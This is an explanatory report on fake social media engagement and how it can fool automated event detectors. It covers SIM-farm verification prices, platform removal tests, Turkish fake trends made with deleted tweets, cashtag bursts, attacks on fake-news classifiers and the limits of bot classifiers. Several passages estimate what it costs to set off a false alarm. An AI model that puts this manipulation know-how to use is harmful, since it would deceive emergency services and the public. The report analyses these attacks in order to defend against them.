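Most platforms text a code to a phone number, and a user must enter the code to open an account. This is supposed to show that a person is behind the account. Companies that run SIM farms, which are banks of thousands of SIM cards, receive the codes for others and charge for each one.

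The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarized the first year's results in December 2025, alongside a paper in the journal *Science*. The researchers found 17 sellers and took prices from four of the largest at any one time. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok.

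The price of a verification depended much more on the country of the phone number than on the platform. Averaged over platforms, a verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

On X and Facebook, someone can register an account in one country and use it to post about another, so fake reports from Japan need not cost 50 times as much as fake reports from Britain. X has recently begun to show an account's country of origin, but many sellers offer ways around this. The country of registration matters more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see an account's phone number. Verifications there cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, and prices rose by 15% and 12% in the month before 61 national elections.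 The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram.

Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from the type of phone number used. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, which businesses rent in bulk, but find it hard to tell a physical SIM card in a SIM farm from one in a customer's phone. Anton Dek, one of the study's lead authors, says that some countries probably see less malicious activity because their SIM cards are expensive.

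Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers used to register fake accounts. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, and from September 2025 sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, although sellers based in Russia still sold foreign ones. A ban in one country mainly moves the trade elsewhere as long as platforms accept numbers from other countries.

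### How much of it the platforms remove

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has bought fake engagement every year or so since 2019 to see what the platforms do about it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the results of the most recent test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them. At least 30,011 accounts delivered the engagement, which included 37,814 likes and 16,025 shares.

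This engagement cost very little, although the exact sum is uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 in one passage, but in another they give the same figure for a separate test with paid adverts, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. Their ten payments to sellers came to about $230, so €252 is the right order of magnitude in either case.

The researchers checked how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks and how many of the accounts remained after five. They also compared the prices of ready-made accounts on three markets.

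| Platform | Price of one account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text, without explaining the difference.

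An X account cost less here than a single verification in the Cambridge index, most likely because the index averages over all countries, while a bulk producer uses the cheapest phone numbers available. A buyer who needs older accounts, or accounts that have already posted, will pay more than either figure.

On average the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account does not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half of the accounts without any effect on the counts. An engagement-weighted detector that uses public counts would therefore still include likes and shares from deleted accounts.

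The Bluesky result affects ECDC, whose episomer tool now collects its posts there. Because episomer counts posts, inflated likes should not trigger its alerts, but fake posts could. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues easily opened Bluesky accounts by hand, although the platform immediately suspended those they created automatically. Fake engagement was also cheaper there than on any of the other platforms.

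Reporting the accounts helped little. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample to each platform, and no platform removed more than a quarter of its sample. X removed only 2.5%, but it had already removed most of the accounts on its own, and those that remained were presumably the hardest to recognise. An emergency centre that notices a group of fake accounts during a flood cannot count on the platform to remove them before the flood is over.

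Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested only engagement that anyone can buy from a commercial seller, and they avoided politics. An organisation that runs its own accounts more carefully might lose fewer of them.

### Mass removals

Companies sometimes announce much larger removals. In late August 2026 X said its safety team had identified a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI data centres in a way that could manipulate the debate on energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that the accounts were gone. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) pointed out that X did not say what the other accounts had posted.

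*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts using an unusual hashtag from X's screenshots and an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had no engagement. Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers.

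This case is a good argument for weighting by followers. If those 59 accounts had all reported a fire in the harbour town within ten minutes, a detector that counts every post once would have raised an alarm, since its threshold is 12. A detector that gives almost no weight to accounts without followers would have ignored them. However, they were throwaway accounts that X caught early, so we can learn little from the case about accounts whose operator has paid for an audience.

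It is also hard to judge a platform by the number of accounts it removes, because that number does not show how many it missed. According to Al Bayan, TikTok announced that it had deleted about 500 million fake accounts in one year, but in the NATO centre's test it removed only 4% of the accounts that had delivered fake engagement. TikTok deleted the fake engagement on a sample of posts that the researchers sent it, but left it on the other posts. Meta publishes how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram, and X had not published any figures for 2025 by the end of the test.

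### Delivery time and the detection window

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found that, on average, 76.5% of the engagement they had ordered arrived within 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. Delivery was fastest on TikTok and Instagram, where most of the engagement arrived within two days. X and YouTube were in the middle, Facebook was slower, and VKontakte was the slowest. The researchers treat slower delivery as a sign that the platforms have become better at blocking fake engagement.

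A 72-hour delivery period is much longer than a detection window. If someone orders 1,000 retweets for a false report and 765 arrive at an even pace over three days, each ten-minute period gets about 1.8 retweets. If the harbour town's detector counted retweets like posts, with its threshold of 12, the order would have to be more than seven times as large to set it off. That would have cost between $580 and $4,000 at 2013 prices.

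A longer window helps the attacker. Over three hours, the same order of 1,000 produces about 32 retweets, more than the 20 that the witness on the quay received in the earlier example. Assuming an even pace may also understate how quickly fake retweets arrive, because the averages cover all platforms and all kinds of engagement, and a seller may deliver a small order within minutes. Someone who controls a few dozen accounts doesn't have to wait for a seller and can create a fake trend by having them all retweet a post at once.

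Unlike retweets, followers do not have to arrive during the event. An operator can buy them weeks ahead and have them added gradually to avoid a suspicious jump, so that the accounts they follow have their full weight when the false report goes out. The main risk is that the platform removes the followers in the meantime. In 2014 some sellers guaranteed that bought followers would stay for at least a year, but on X in 2025 four out of five fake accounts were gone after five weeks.

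### What a false alarm would cost

We can apply these prices to the harbour town, where a false alarm takes either 13 ordinary accounts or, if the detector counts each post from a large account as five posts, three accounts with 10,000 followers each.

At the Cambridge average price for X, verifying 13 accounts cost $1.30. The 30,000 followers for the other plan would have cost $60 at the lowest price of 2014, and between $120 and $650 at 2013 prices. Using large accounts saves the attacker ten small ones, so buying the followers is worthwhile only if a believable small account costs more than about $6. A bare account costs a few cents, but one with a plausible history takes time or money to build. The bonus for large accounts is therefore unlikely to make this attack cheaper, and it does not make it more expensive, because 13 small accounts still work.

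To make an attack more expensive, the detector would have to give small accounts less weight. Suppose each post counts one point for every 2,000 followers, so that an account with 10,000 still counts as five. Then 13 accounts without followers would score nothing, and the attacker would have to buy about 26,000 followers. These would cost $52 at the lowest 2014 price or up to about $560 at 2013 prices, compared with $1.30 before. But the witness on the quay, who has 40 followers, would count for only 0.02 points, and it would take more than 600 people like him to set off the alarm.

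Each further false report also costs the attacker less, because the same followers add weight to it until the platform removes them or someone notices that the accounts have been wrong before.

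## Fake bursts and fake retweets

### Fake trends in Turkey

Someone in Turkey manipulated a real burst detector, Twitter's trends list, much as 13 cheap accounts would manipulate the imaginary one in the harbour town. The list shows the most popular words and hashtags at the moment, and in 2019 Twitter updated it every five minutes from recent tweets. Twitter kept the algorithm secret, so outsiders don't know whether it gave extra weight to accounts with many followers.

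*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) explains how the attack worked. The operator chose a keyword, such as a political slogan or the name of a betting site, and had hundreds of accounts each tweet it once within a few minutes. Software filled the rest of each tweet with random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted their tweets, usually within ten minutes. The keyword still trended because the algorithm did not check whether the tweets it had counted had been deleted. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases (71%), the accounts had deleted every attack tweet before the keyword reached the trends list. Anyone who clicked on the trend then found an almost empty page, which the customer could fill with their own posts.

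Some of the accounts came from the trade in fake followers. The researchers opened a new account and signed it up for a free-follower service that asked for the account's password. Over the next six months, someone used the account to post and delete 563 tweets.

To count the fake trends, Elmas and colleagues used an archive that holds 1% of all tweets and records deletions. They labelled several thousand trends by hand and built a classifier. It classifies a trend as fake if the archive contains at least four deleted tweets made of random words (about 400 on the whole platform) and more than 45% of all random-word tweets have been deleted. On 851 trends from February 2019 onwards, it detected 98.9% of the fake ones and misclassified no genuine ones. However, the people who labelled the trends had looked for the same random words and deletions, so the test does not show how many fake trends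 of other kinds the classifier missed.

The researchers found 19,485 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had taken part. The fake trends made up only 6.6% of Turkey's top 50 trends, but the attackers aimed for the top of the list. From 18 June to 1 September 2019, the researchers recorded the list every five minutes. On an average day, 47% of the top five trends in Turkey were fake, and the Turkish attacks alone accounted for 20% of the top ten worldwide. The share in Turkey's top five reached 68% four days before the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election, so this period may not be typical.

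The researchers estimate that 95% of the attacks succeeded. This is probably too high, because the classifier detects only attacks of about 400 tweets or more, and smaller attempts are more likely to fail.

Fake trends typically reached the trending list within about five minutes of the tweets behind them, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes. This is a problem for early warning, because a detector that reacts quickly to steep bursts will catch an explosion sooner but will also be easier to fool with fake bursts.

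### What the attack means for other detectors

Any detector that counts posts as they arrive and never checks whether they have been deleted has the same weakness. If 13 accounts report a fire in the harbour town and delete their posts after five minutes, the detector still counts 13 at the end of its ten-minute window. If it checked that the posts still existed before raising the alarm, whoever runs the accounts would have to leave them online for longer, and the person on duty could read them.

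The attackers also faked locations. Fake trends accounted for 25% of the tweets in the data but 78% of those with a geotag, a location attached to the tweet itself. Over one week, 384 of 3,140 active attack accounts appeared to post from at least two places, covering an average distance of 24,582 km. A detector that used geotags instead of the town in the user's profile would therefore still be easy to deceive.

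Elmas and colleagues do not report how many followers the accounts had, so it is unclear whether weighting by followers would have stopped the attacks. Of the 1,031 accounts they examined by hand, 304 were inactive apart from the attacks, and a low weight might have neutralised some of these. But 486 looked like the accounts of real people who held ordinary conversations, and the researchers suspect that the operators had hijacked most of them. A hijacked account still has its owner's real followers, so it would keep its full weight.

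The deletions also mislead researchers who collect tweets afterwards. In September 2018 an attack pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians Get Out" onto the list, and many people then joined the discussion. At least five studies attributed the trend to the public because the tweets that had started it were gone. Test data for event detectors can have the same problem when researchers download the tweets later from a list of IDs, making a fake burst look spontaneous.

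### Fake trends since 2019

The attacks continued after the study. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) applied the same method to data up to the end of 2022 and raised the totals to about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts.

| Period | Average share of fake trends in Turkey's top five |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
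| 2020 | 21% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

In early April 2023 the share varied between 9% and 35%. These are probably underestimates, since the 1% sample contains no tweets for some trends.

The researchers told Twitter about the deletion problem in July 2019 and June 2020, but the company did not fix it. From June 2018 onwards, it removed or locked thousands of accounts at a time on at least six occasions, but the operators soon replaced them each time. Of the accounts that still existed in 2023, 65% had joined their first attack more than a year after registration. A detector that treated only new accounts as suspicious would have missed most of these accounts.

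The figures for April 2023 appear to be the latest published, so it is unclear whether X now ignores deleted posts. The 47% comes from one summer in Turkey and may not match the share on X today. That share has also become harder for outsiders to measure since X ended free access to its data. X also no longer provides information about the apps that accounts use. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) found that this information made it slightly easier to detect coordinated accounts in 43 influence operations that Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021.

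An operator with enough supporters can create a trend without bots or hijacked accounts. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party, which won India's 2019 general election. They found 75 campaigns in which organisers sent volunteers lists of ready-made tweets to post at an agreed time. According to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), the hashtags of 62 of these campaigns trended across India on the day of the campaign.

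*Towards Understanding Trends Manipulation in Pakistan Twitter* (Kausar, Tahir and Mehmood, 2021) studied 665 trending hashtags from three separate weeks. Its classifier identified 4.4% of the accounts as manipulators, and 51.5% of these were run by people. That split is approximate, because the study's bot classifier labelled 52% of all the accounts as bots, which is implausibly high. If it labelled too many accounts as bots, people made up an even larger share of the manipulators.

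### Retweets by bots and by people

A detector that weights posts by retweets treats each retweet as one person's decision to pass something on. Ferrara (2017), in *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion*, tested how far bots shaped the discussion of the 2016 US presidential election, using 20.7 million tweets by 2.8 million accounts. A bot-detection program checked the 50,000 most active accounts and classed 7,183 as likely bots. From this, Ferrara estimated that 400,000 bots wrote about 19% of the tweets. Very active accounts are more likely to be automated, so the 400,000 estimate is probably too high, but the 7,183 likely bots alone wrote 11% of all the tweets. Ferrara does not say what share of retweets came from bots.

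People retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other people, but they replied to other people roughly ten times as much as to bots. A detector therefore cannot correct a retweet count just by removing the bots' retweets. Suppose a false report of a fire gets 30 retweets from bots and 20 from people who believe it. A perfect bot filter would leave 20, the same number as the witness on the quay received.

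The same problem arises with accounts that coordinate, whether or not software runs them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) examines retweet cascades, the chains of retweets that start from one post. The share of links that joined a coordinated account to an ordinary one levelled off at about 50%, however many coordinated accounts took part. This shows that ordinary users mixed with coordinated accounts, but not that they were especially easy to fool, because random retweeting would also produce a maximum of 50%.

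Even so, it seems harder for bots to attract retweets than followers. Ferrara also studied 74,000 accounts that had repeatedly posted adverts in tweets about tobacco and e-cigarettes in 2015. More than 46,000 of them gained followers faster than they followed others, partly because many followed one another, but they received few retweets per tweet. Only 438 accounts did well on both measures, and a manual check found no bots among them. Weighting by followers would have promoted many of the 46,000 spam accounts, while weighting by retweets would have left most of them with little influence. This advantage disappears if a bot operator uses some accounts to retweet the others.

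X, which now calls retweets reposts, also lets a user undo a repost and then repost the same post. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied 4.43 billion reposts, made from April 2025 to March 2026, of posts that X had classed as Japanese. They found 895,086 posts that at least one account had reposted three or more times, and one account reposted a single post more than 4,400 times. But repeats were rare, and the typical gap between them was about nine hours, so they would add little within a ten-minute window.

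Undoing a repost presumably lowers the repost count shown on the post, so a detector that reads this count should be safe from an account that repeatedly reposts and undoes the same post. A detector that adds up reposts as they arrive would count that account several times unless it counted each account only once.

Toya and colleagues also found that the number of new users a post went on to attract depended more on the reposting account's estimated reach than on how often the account repeated its repost. They had no follower counts, so they estimated reach from how many new users had reacted after the account's earlier reposts.

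### Replies triggered by keywords

A detector could also use public reply counts as an engagement signal. *TBTrackerX* (Akhtar, Masood and colleagues, 2026) studies bots that reply whenever a post contains certain words. It covers only replies, not fake retweets or trends.

In March 2024 the researchers used an account on X to post short requests for help, each containing one of ten keywords, such as "hacked" or the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. They received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Some came from freelancers offering to design logos or write essays, but most were attempts at fraud or adverts for illegal products. Even if the account posted every keyword twice a day, it received more than seven replies per post. A detector that counted replies would have treated them as a sign that people were interested in the posts. Likewise, a true report that someone had hacked the harbour's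 computers could attract dozens of replies from scammers.

The replies were worded differently but meant much the same. A detector that compares words might not group them, and one that compares meanings could wrongly count them as reports from many independent witnesses. X was slow to act, and by December 2024 it had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the type of fraud.

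### Fake bursts about stocks

Twitter users mark posts about a company with a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by the company's stock symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple. Some automatic trading systems use social media posts to decide what to buy, so a fake burst can make money for someone who already owns the shares.

Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, collected about nine million tweets with cashtags between May and September 2017. They counted the tweets about each of 6,689 stocks hour by hour and called an hour a peak if

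tweets in that hour > mean + 10 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the hourly count usually varies. If the harbour town's detector finds 4 posts in an average period, with a standard deviation of 2, this rule would set the threshold at 24 instead of 12.

Even this strict rule found 1,926 peaks. On average, 60% of the tweets in a peak were retweets, compared with 23% of the tweets collected. Many of the tweets in these peaks named a few large companies next to several small ones from unrelated industries, apparently so that people who searched for the large companies would see the small ones. Of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets, a bot-detection program classed 71% as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% within a few months. A higher threshold does not stop someone who can order retweets in bulk, and a detector that gave extra weight to retweets would have scored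 these peaks even higher.

Cresci and colleagues did not test whether any trading system bought shares because of these peaks, but they describe an earlier case, based on a press report. In 2014, trading programs apparently picked up a fake discussion about Cynk Technology, an unknown company, and bought so many of its shares that it was briefly worth $6 billion. By the time analysts noticed, investors had lost a lot of money. This is the clearest example of a fake signal misleading automated systems, but a single press report is weak evidence that programs rather than people caused the rise.

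A hijacked account can do similar damage without any fake engagement. In 2013 someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that President Obama had been injured in an attack. Share prices fell, briefly cutting the stock market's value by $136 billion. The account's large following was genuine, so a detector that weighted posts by followers would have given this post more weight than almost any other.

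### A controlled test on a fake news classifier

No study in this section measured how often added engagement changes a detector's decision. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran the closest controlled test in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. They simulated attacks on classifiers that label news items as real or fake based on their text and the users who shared them. The Twitter data covered political stories fact-checked by PolitiFact and celebrity stories fact-checked by GossipCop.

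The classifiers were graph neural networks, programs that learn from a network of connected things, in this case users and the news items they shared. They classify a news item using information about the item and its sharers, including what else those sharers have shared. An account that has shared a fake story can therefore make that story look more credible by also sharing real ones.

As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores a story by the average percentage of fake news among each sharer's other items, and labels it fake above 50%. Four accounts have shared the story, and each has shared one other item, which was also fake, so the score is 100%. An attacker who controls three of the accounts has each of them share four real stories. Only one in five of those three accounts' other items is now fake, so the average over all four accounts falls to 40% and the classifier accepts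 the story. If 100 such accounts had shared the story, the same attack would only lower the score to 97.6%.

Wang and colleagues used existing accounts from the data to represent three types of attacking account. Bots were accounts that had shared one item. Cyborgs, which people and software run together, had shared more than ten. Paid workers had shared more than 20, all of them real news. For PolitiFact, the attacker had 100 bots that could add one share each, 50 cyborgs that could add three and 20 paid workers that could add five. For GossipCop, there were 1,000 bots, 500 cyborgs and 100 paid workers. A learning algorithm chose which items the accounts shared.

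The table shows the percentage of fake stories that each classifier labeled as real after the attack. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are three common types of graph neural network.

| Accounts used | PolitiFact: GCN | PolitiFact: GAT | PolitiFact: GraphSAGE | GossipCop: GCN | GossipCop: GAT | GossipCop: GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 82% | 17% | 16% | 45% | 14% | 23% |
| Cyborgs | 91% | 15% | 18% | 52% | 18% | 32% |
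| Paid workers | 86% | 8% | 13% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| All three | 92% | 33% | 28% | 64% | 21% | 36% |

The GCN classifier was by far the easiest to fool. It relies on a weighted average, which a few unusual values can shift a long way. The lower attack success rates for the other two are hard to interpret, because the classifiers misclassified 12% to 20% of all stories even without an attack. A success rate of 15% may therefore include many stories that they would have misclassified anyway.

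Paid workers do not stand out in the table because there were so few of them. When Wang and colleagues gave each type of attacker the same budget, paid workers did best against all three classifiers. A history of sharing real news is therefore valuable to an attacker, and a detector that rewards it gives operators a reason to build up or buy accounts that have one.

The attack could also make real stories look fake. With all three types of account, the GCN classifier labeled 89% of the real GossipCop stories as fake. In a crisis, this kind of attack could hide a real event.

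These percentages should not be applied directly to event detection, because the classifiers had no time limit and were used to check whether a finished story was true, not whether something was happening. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could see the whole network and knew which type of classifier to expect. However, Rahimizadeh and Shayegan's formula is easier to attack than these classifiers, since every added retweet raises the score and the attacker doesn't need to learn which posts to share.

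The attack worked much better on stories that had few shares. In a separate test with paid workers only, it fooled the GCN classifier on 30% of PolitiFact stories with fewer than ten shares, but on only 6% of those with 100 or more. For GossipCop the figures were 22% and 2%. An event detector usually has to decide while a post still has few shares, when engagement is easiest to manipulate.

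## Detecting bots one account at a time

The obvious fix is to remove bots before counting anything. If a program could recognise automated accounts, the harbour town's detector could ignore their posts and subtract their follows and retweets, leaving only the counts that come from people. Researchers have built such programs for more than a decade, mostly for Twitter, and most of them judge each account separately.

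### How an account classifier works

The best-known example is Botometer, which Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that the service had received more than one million requests since its launch. According to *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), the program downloaded up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account, then turned them into 1,150 numbers, called features, from six families.

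| Family | Examples of what the program measured |
|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account, followers, digits in the user name, default picture |
| Contacts | Popularity and language of the users who retweet or mention the account |
| Network | Shape of the networks formed by retweets, mentions and shared hashtags |
| Timing | Time between one tweet and the next |
| Text | Length of tweets, variety of words, share of verbs and adjectives |
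| Sentiment | Emoticons, how happy or excited the words are |

The classifier was trained on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from a honeypot, a set of decoy accounts that researchers had put on Twitter to attract spammers. The classifier is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account's features and labels the account "bot" or "human". The account's score is the share of trees that label it "bot", so 0.7 means 70 trees out of 100. Yang and colleagues found that many users misread such a score as a 70% chance that the account was a bot.

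The usual measure of a bot classifier's quality is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human account. If three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two people score 0.5 and 0.2, the bot scores higher in five of the six bot-person pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The curve plots the share of bots caught against the share of people wrongly flagged, for every possible score cutoff.

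Varol and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.95 on honeypot accounts held out of training. Profile features alone and text features alone each reached more than 0.9.

### Where the 9 to 15% comes from

In the same study, Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They monitored about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept accounts with an English-language profile that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months. The classifier scored all of the roughly 14 million accounts that remained.

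To turn scores into a share of bots, the researchers needed a cutoff. They drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the scored accounts and labelled these 3,000 by hand with the help of four volunteers. Then they chose the cutoff that agreed best with the labels. The estimated share of bots was 9% with a classifier trained only on the old honeypot bots, and up to 15% with one trained on the new labels, which included more sophisticated bots.

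The labels were uncertain, since two people who judged the same account agreed only 75% of the time. When the results were weighted to match all 14 million accounts, the honeypot classifier agreed with the labels on 86% of accounts. The 14% on which they disagreed is more than the 9% that the classifier counted as bots. If the 86% and 9% figures use the same cutoff, the share of bots according to the labels could be anything from 5% to 23%, depending on how many of the disagreements were accounts labeled as people that the classifier counted as bots.

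The estimate also leaves out accounts that posted less than about once a day. Many bought followers rarely post, so the estimate is little help in judging how much of an account's audience is fake.

### Bots that look like people

Classifiers do worse on bots that are newer than their training data. In the 2017 study, the honeypot classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on accounts the researchers had labelled by hand, and rose to 0.94 once they added those accounts to the training data.

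*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder case. In the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, one candidate hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated accounts. Their profiles used stolen photos and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers, most of them genuine. The accounts posted a few harmless tweets a day, such as quotations and songs, but whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes.

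BotOrNot caught only 21% of these accounts and wrongly flagged 8% of genuine ones, though it caught 95% of a group that advertised Amazon products. Cresci and colleagues also paid 247 people to classify accounts, with at least three judging each one. The workers recognised 91% of older spambots but only 24% of the newer kind. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of the three newer groups, compared with 73% of a batch of bought followers.

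Missing the Rome accounts would be especially harmful to an engagement-weighted detector, because their genuine followers would have given their posts extra weight and their retweets raised the candidate's counts. The accounts looked suspicious only as a group, and programs that compared accounts with one another caught more than 90% of them.

### People who look like bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts they expected to be easy to classify. The people were members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and most of the bots openly described themselves as bots. The researchers added accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, and collected scores for all the accounts every day for three months in 2019. The AUC was 0.85 overall, 0.93 for telling the American politicians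 from bots, and only 0.77 for the Germans.

An AUC does not depend on how common bots are, but precision does:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of accounts that are bots, r is the recall, and f is the share of people whom the classifier wrongly flags. A classifier that used only profile and history features caught 88.2% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of people (Katyal, 2026, *Account-history features for social bot detection*). As an example, the table applies these rates to 10,000 accounts.

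| Share of bots | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (as in Katyal's data) | 3,793 | 194 | 95% |
| 15% | 1,323 | 289 | 82% |
| 5% | 441 | 323 | 58% |
| 1% | 88 | 337 | 21% |

Every row uses the same classifier. When bots are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the many human accounts produces more false alarms than there are bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts resampled so that 15% were bots, using a cutoff of 0.76 from an earlier study. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 80% of the bots. When German politicians were the only human accounts, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 90% of the bots. Over three months, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

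For event detection, the filter's accuracy matters less than which people it removes. If 30 residents report a real fire and the filter wrongly drops 3.4% of them, it loses one report, and the remaining 29 are still far above the threshold of 12. But the errors are not random. Most of the 27 German politicians whom Botometer misclassified had hardly used their accounts. Varol and colleagues found that the classifier tended to flag people who tweet in several languages, organisations whose staff share an account, and accounts that automatically copy posts from other platforms. In the harbour town, the filter could therefore drop a resident who sees the smoke but rarely uses their account, a sailor from abroad, and the fire service.

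Filtering out an account does the most damage when an alarm depends on a single tweet, as some alarms from ECDC's old Twitter tool did, because removing the tweet's author also removes the alarm.

### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Many classifiers get nearly perfect results on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled accounts. To test whether the benchmarks were too easy, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained decision trees limited to four questions per account on 11 of them. The trees came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy on all but one of the benchmarks that had published results for comparison.

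Their most striking example is the collection that Cresci and colleagues published with the Rome study. Checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated its people from its bots with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on monitoring natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake and asked for details. A classifier that learned this rule would label any account that tweeted about a made-up earthquake as human.

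Other benchmarks had similar flaws. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, against 87% for the best published method. Its builders had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled all verified accounts as human. In the honeypot dataset on which Botometer was first trained, two questions in sequence gave 91% accuracy, and the date an account joined Twitter was one of the most useful clues. The spammers in that dataset were collected over about eight months, and few of their accounts were old.

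If bots were simple, such rules would also work on other benchmarks. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine benchmarks and tested them on a tenth, leaving out each of the ten in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. For six of the ten benchmarks, the result was between 52% and 57%. The three best results, between 77% and 84%, were for benchmarks that shared data with the others or came from researchers who had used similar methods. A high score on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would recognise the accounts in a new fake burst.

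### The developers' replies

Several developers of bot detectors, including a member of the Botometer team, answered the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They argue that no collection of bots could be complete, because bots come in groups that one operator creates for one purpose, and nobody knows how many groups remain undiscovered. The members of each group resemble one another, so peculiar patterns in a benchmark would come from the bots themselves as well as from collectors' mistakes. This explains part of what Hays and colleagues found, but not the earthquake rule or the verified badge, which concern how researchers chose the human accounts.

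Cresci and colleagues also object that Hays and colleagues compared tiny classifiers fitted to one benchmark with general ones that have to work everywhere, and tested only classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Methods that look for similar behaviour within a group don't need labels. Both sides agree on the main practical point: Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

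Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), the harshest critics, concluded in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that studies using Botometer had only investigated its false positives. They also said they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil judged a whole field by one detector and counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. The claim about malicious bots is also hard to reconcile with the Rome accounts, although the researchers who discovered those accounts also labelled them. Gallwitz and Kreil's demand that studies publish the IDs of the accounts they call bots is reasonable, because nobody can check the claims otherwise.

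In version 4, Botometer's developers replaced the single classifier with one for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers, and used the most confident classifier's answer. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues reported in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) that this raised the F1 score on unfamiliar accounts by an average of 56%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that version 4 was better, but thought that changing scores and the lack of training data in other languages remained problems.

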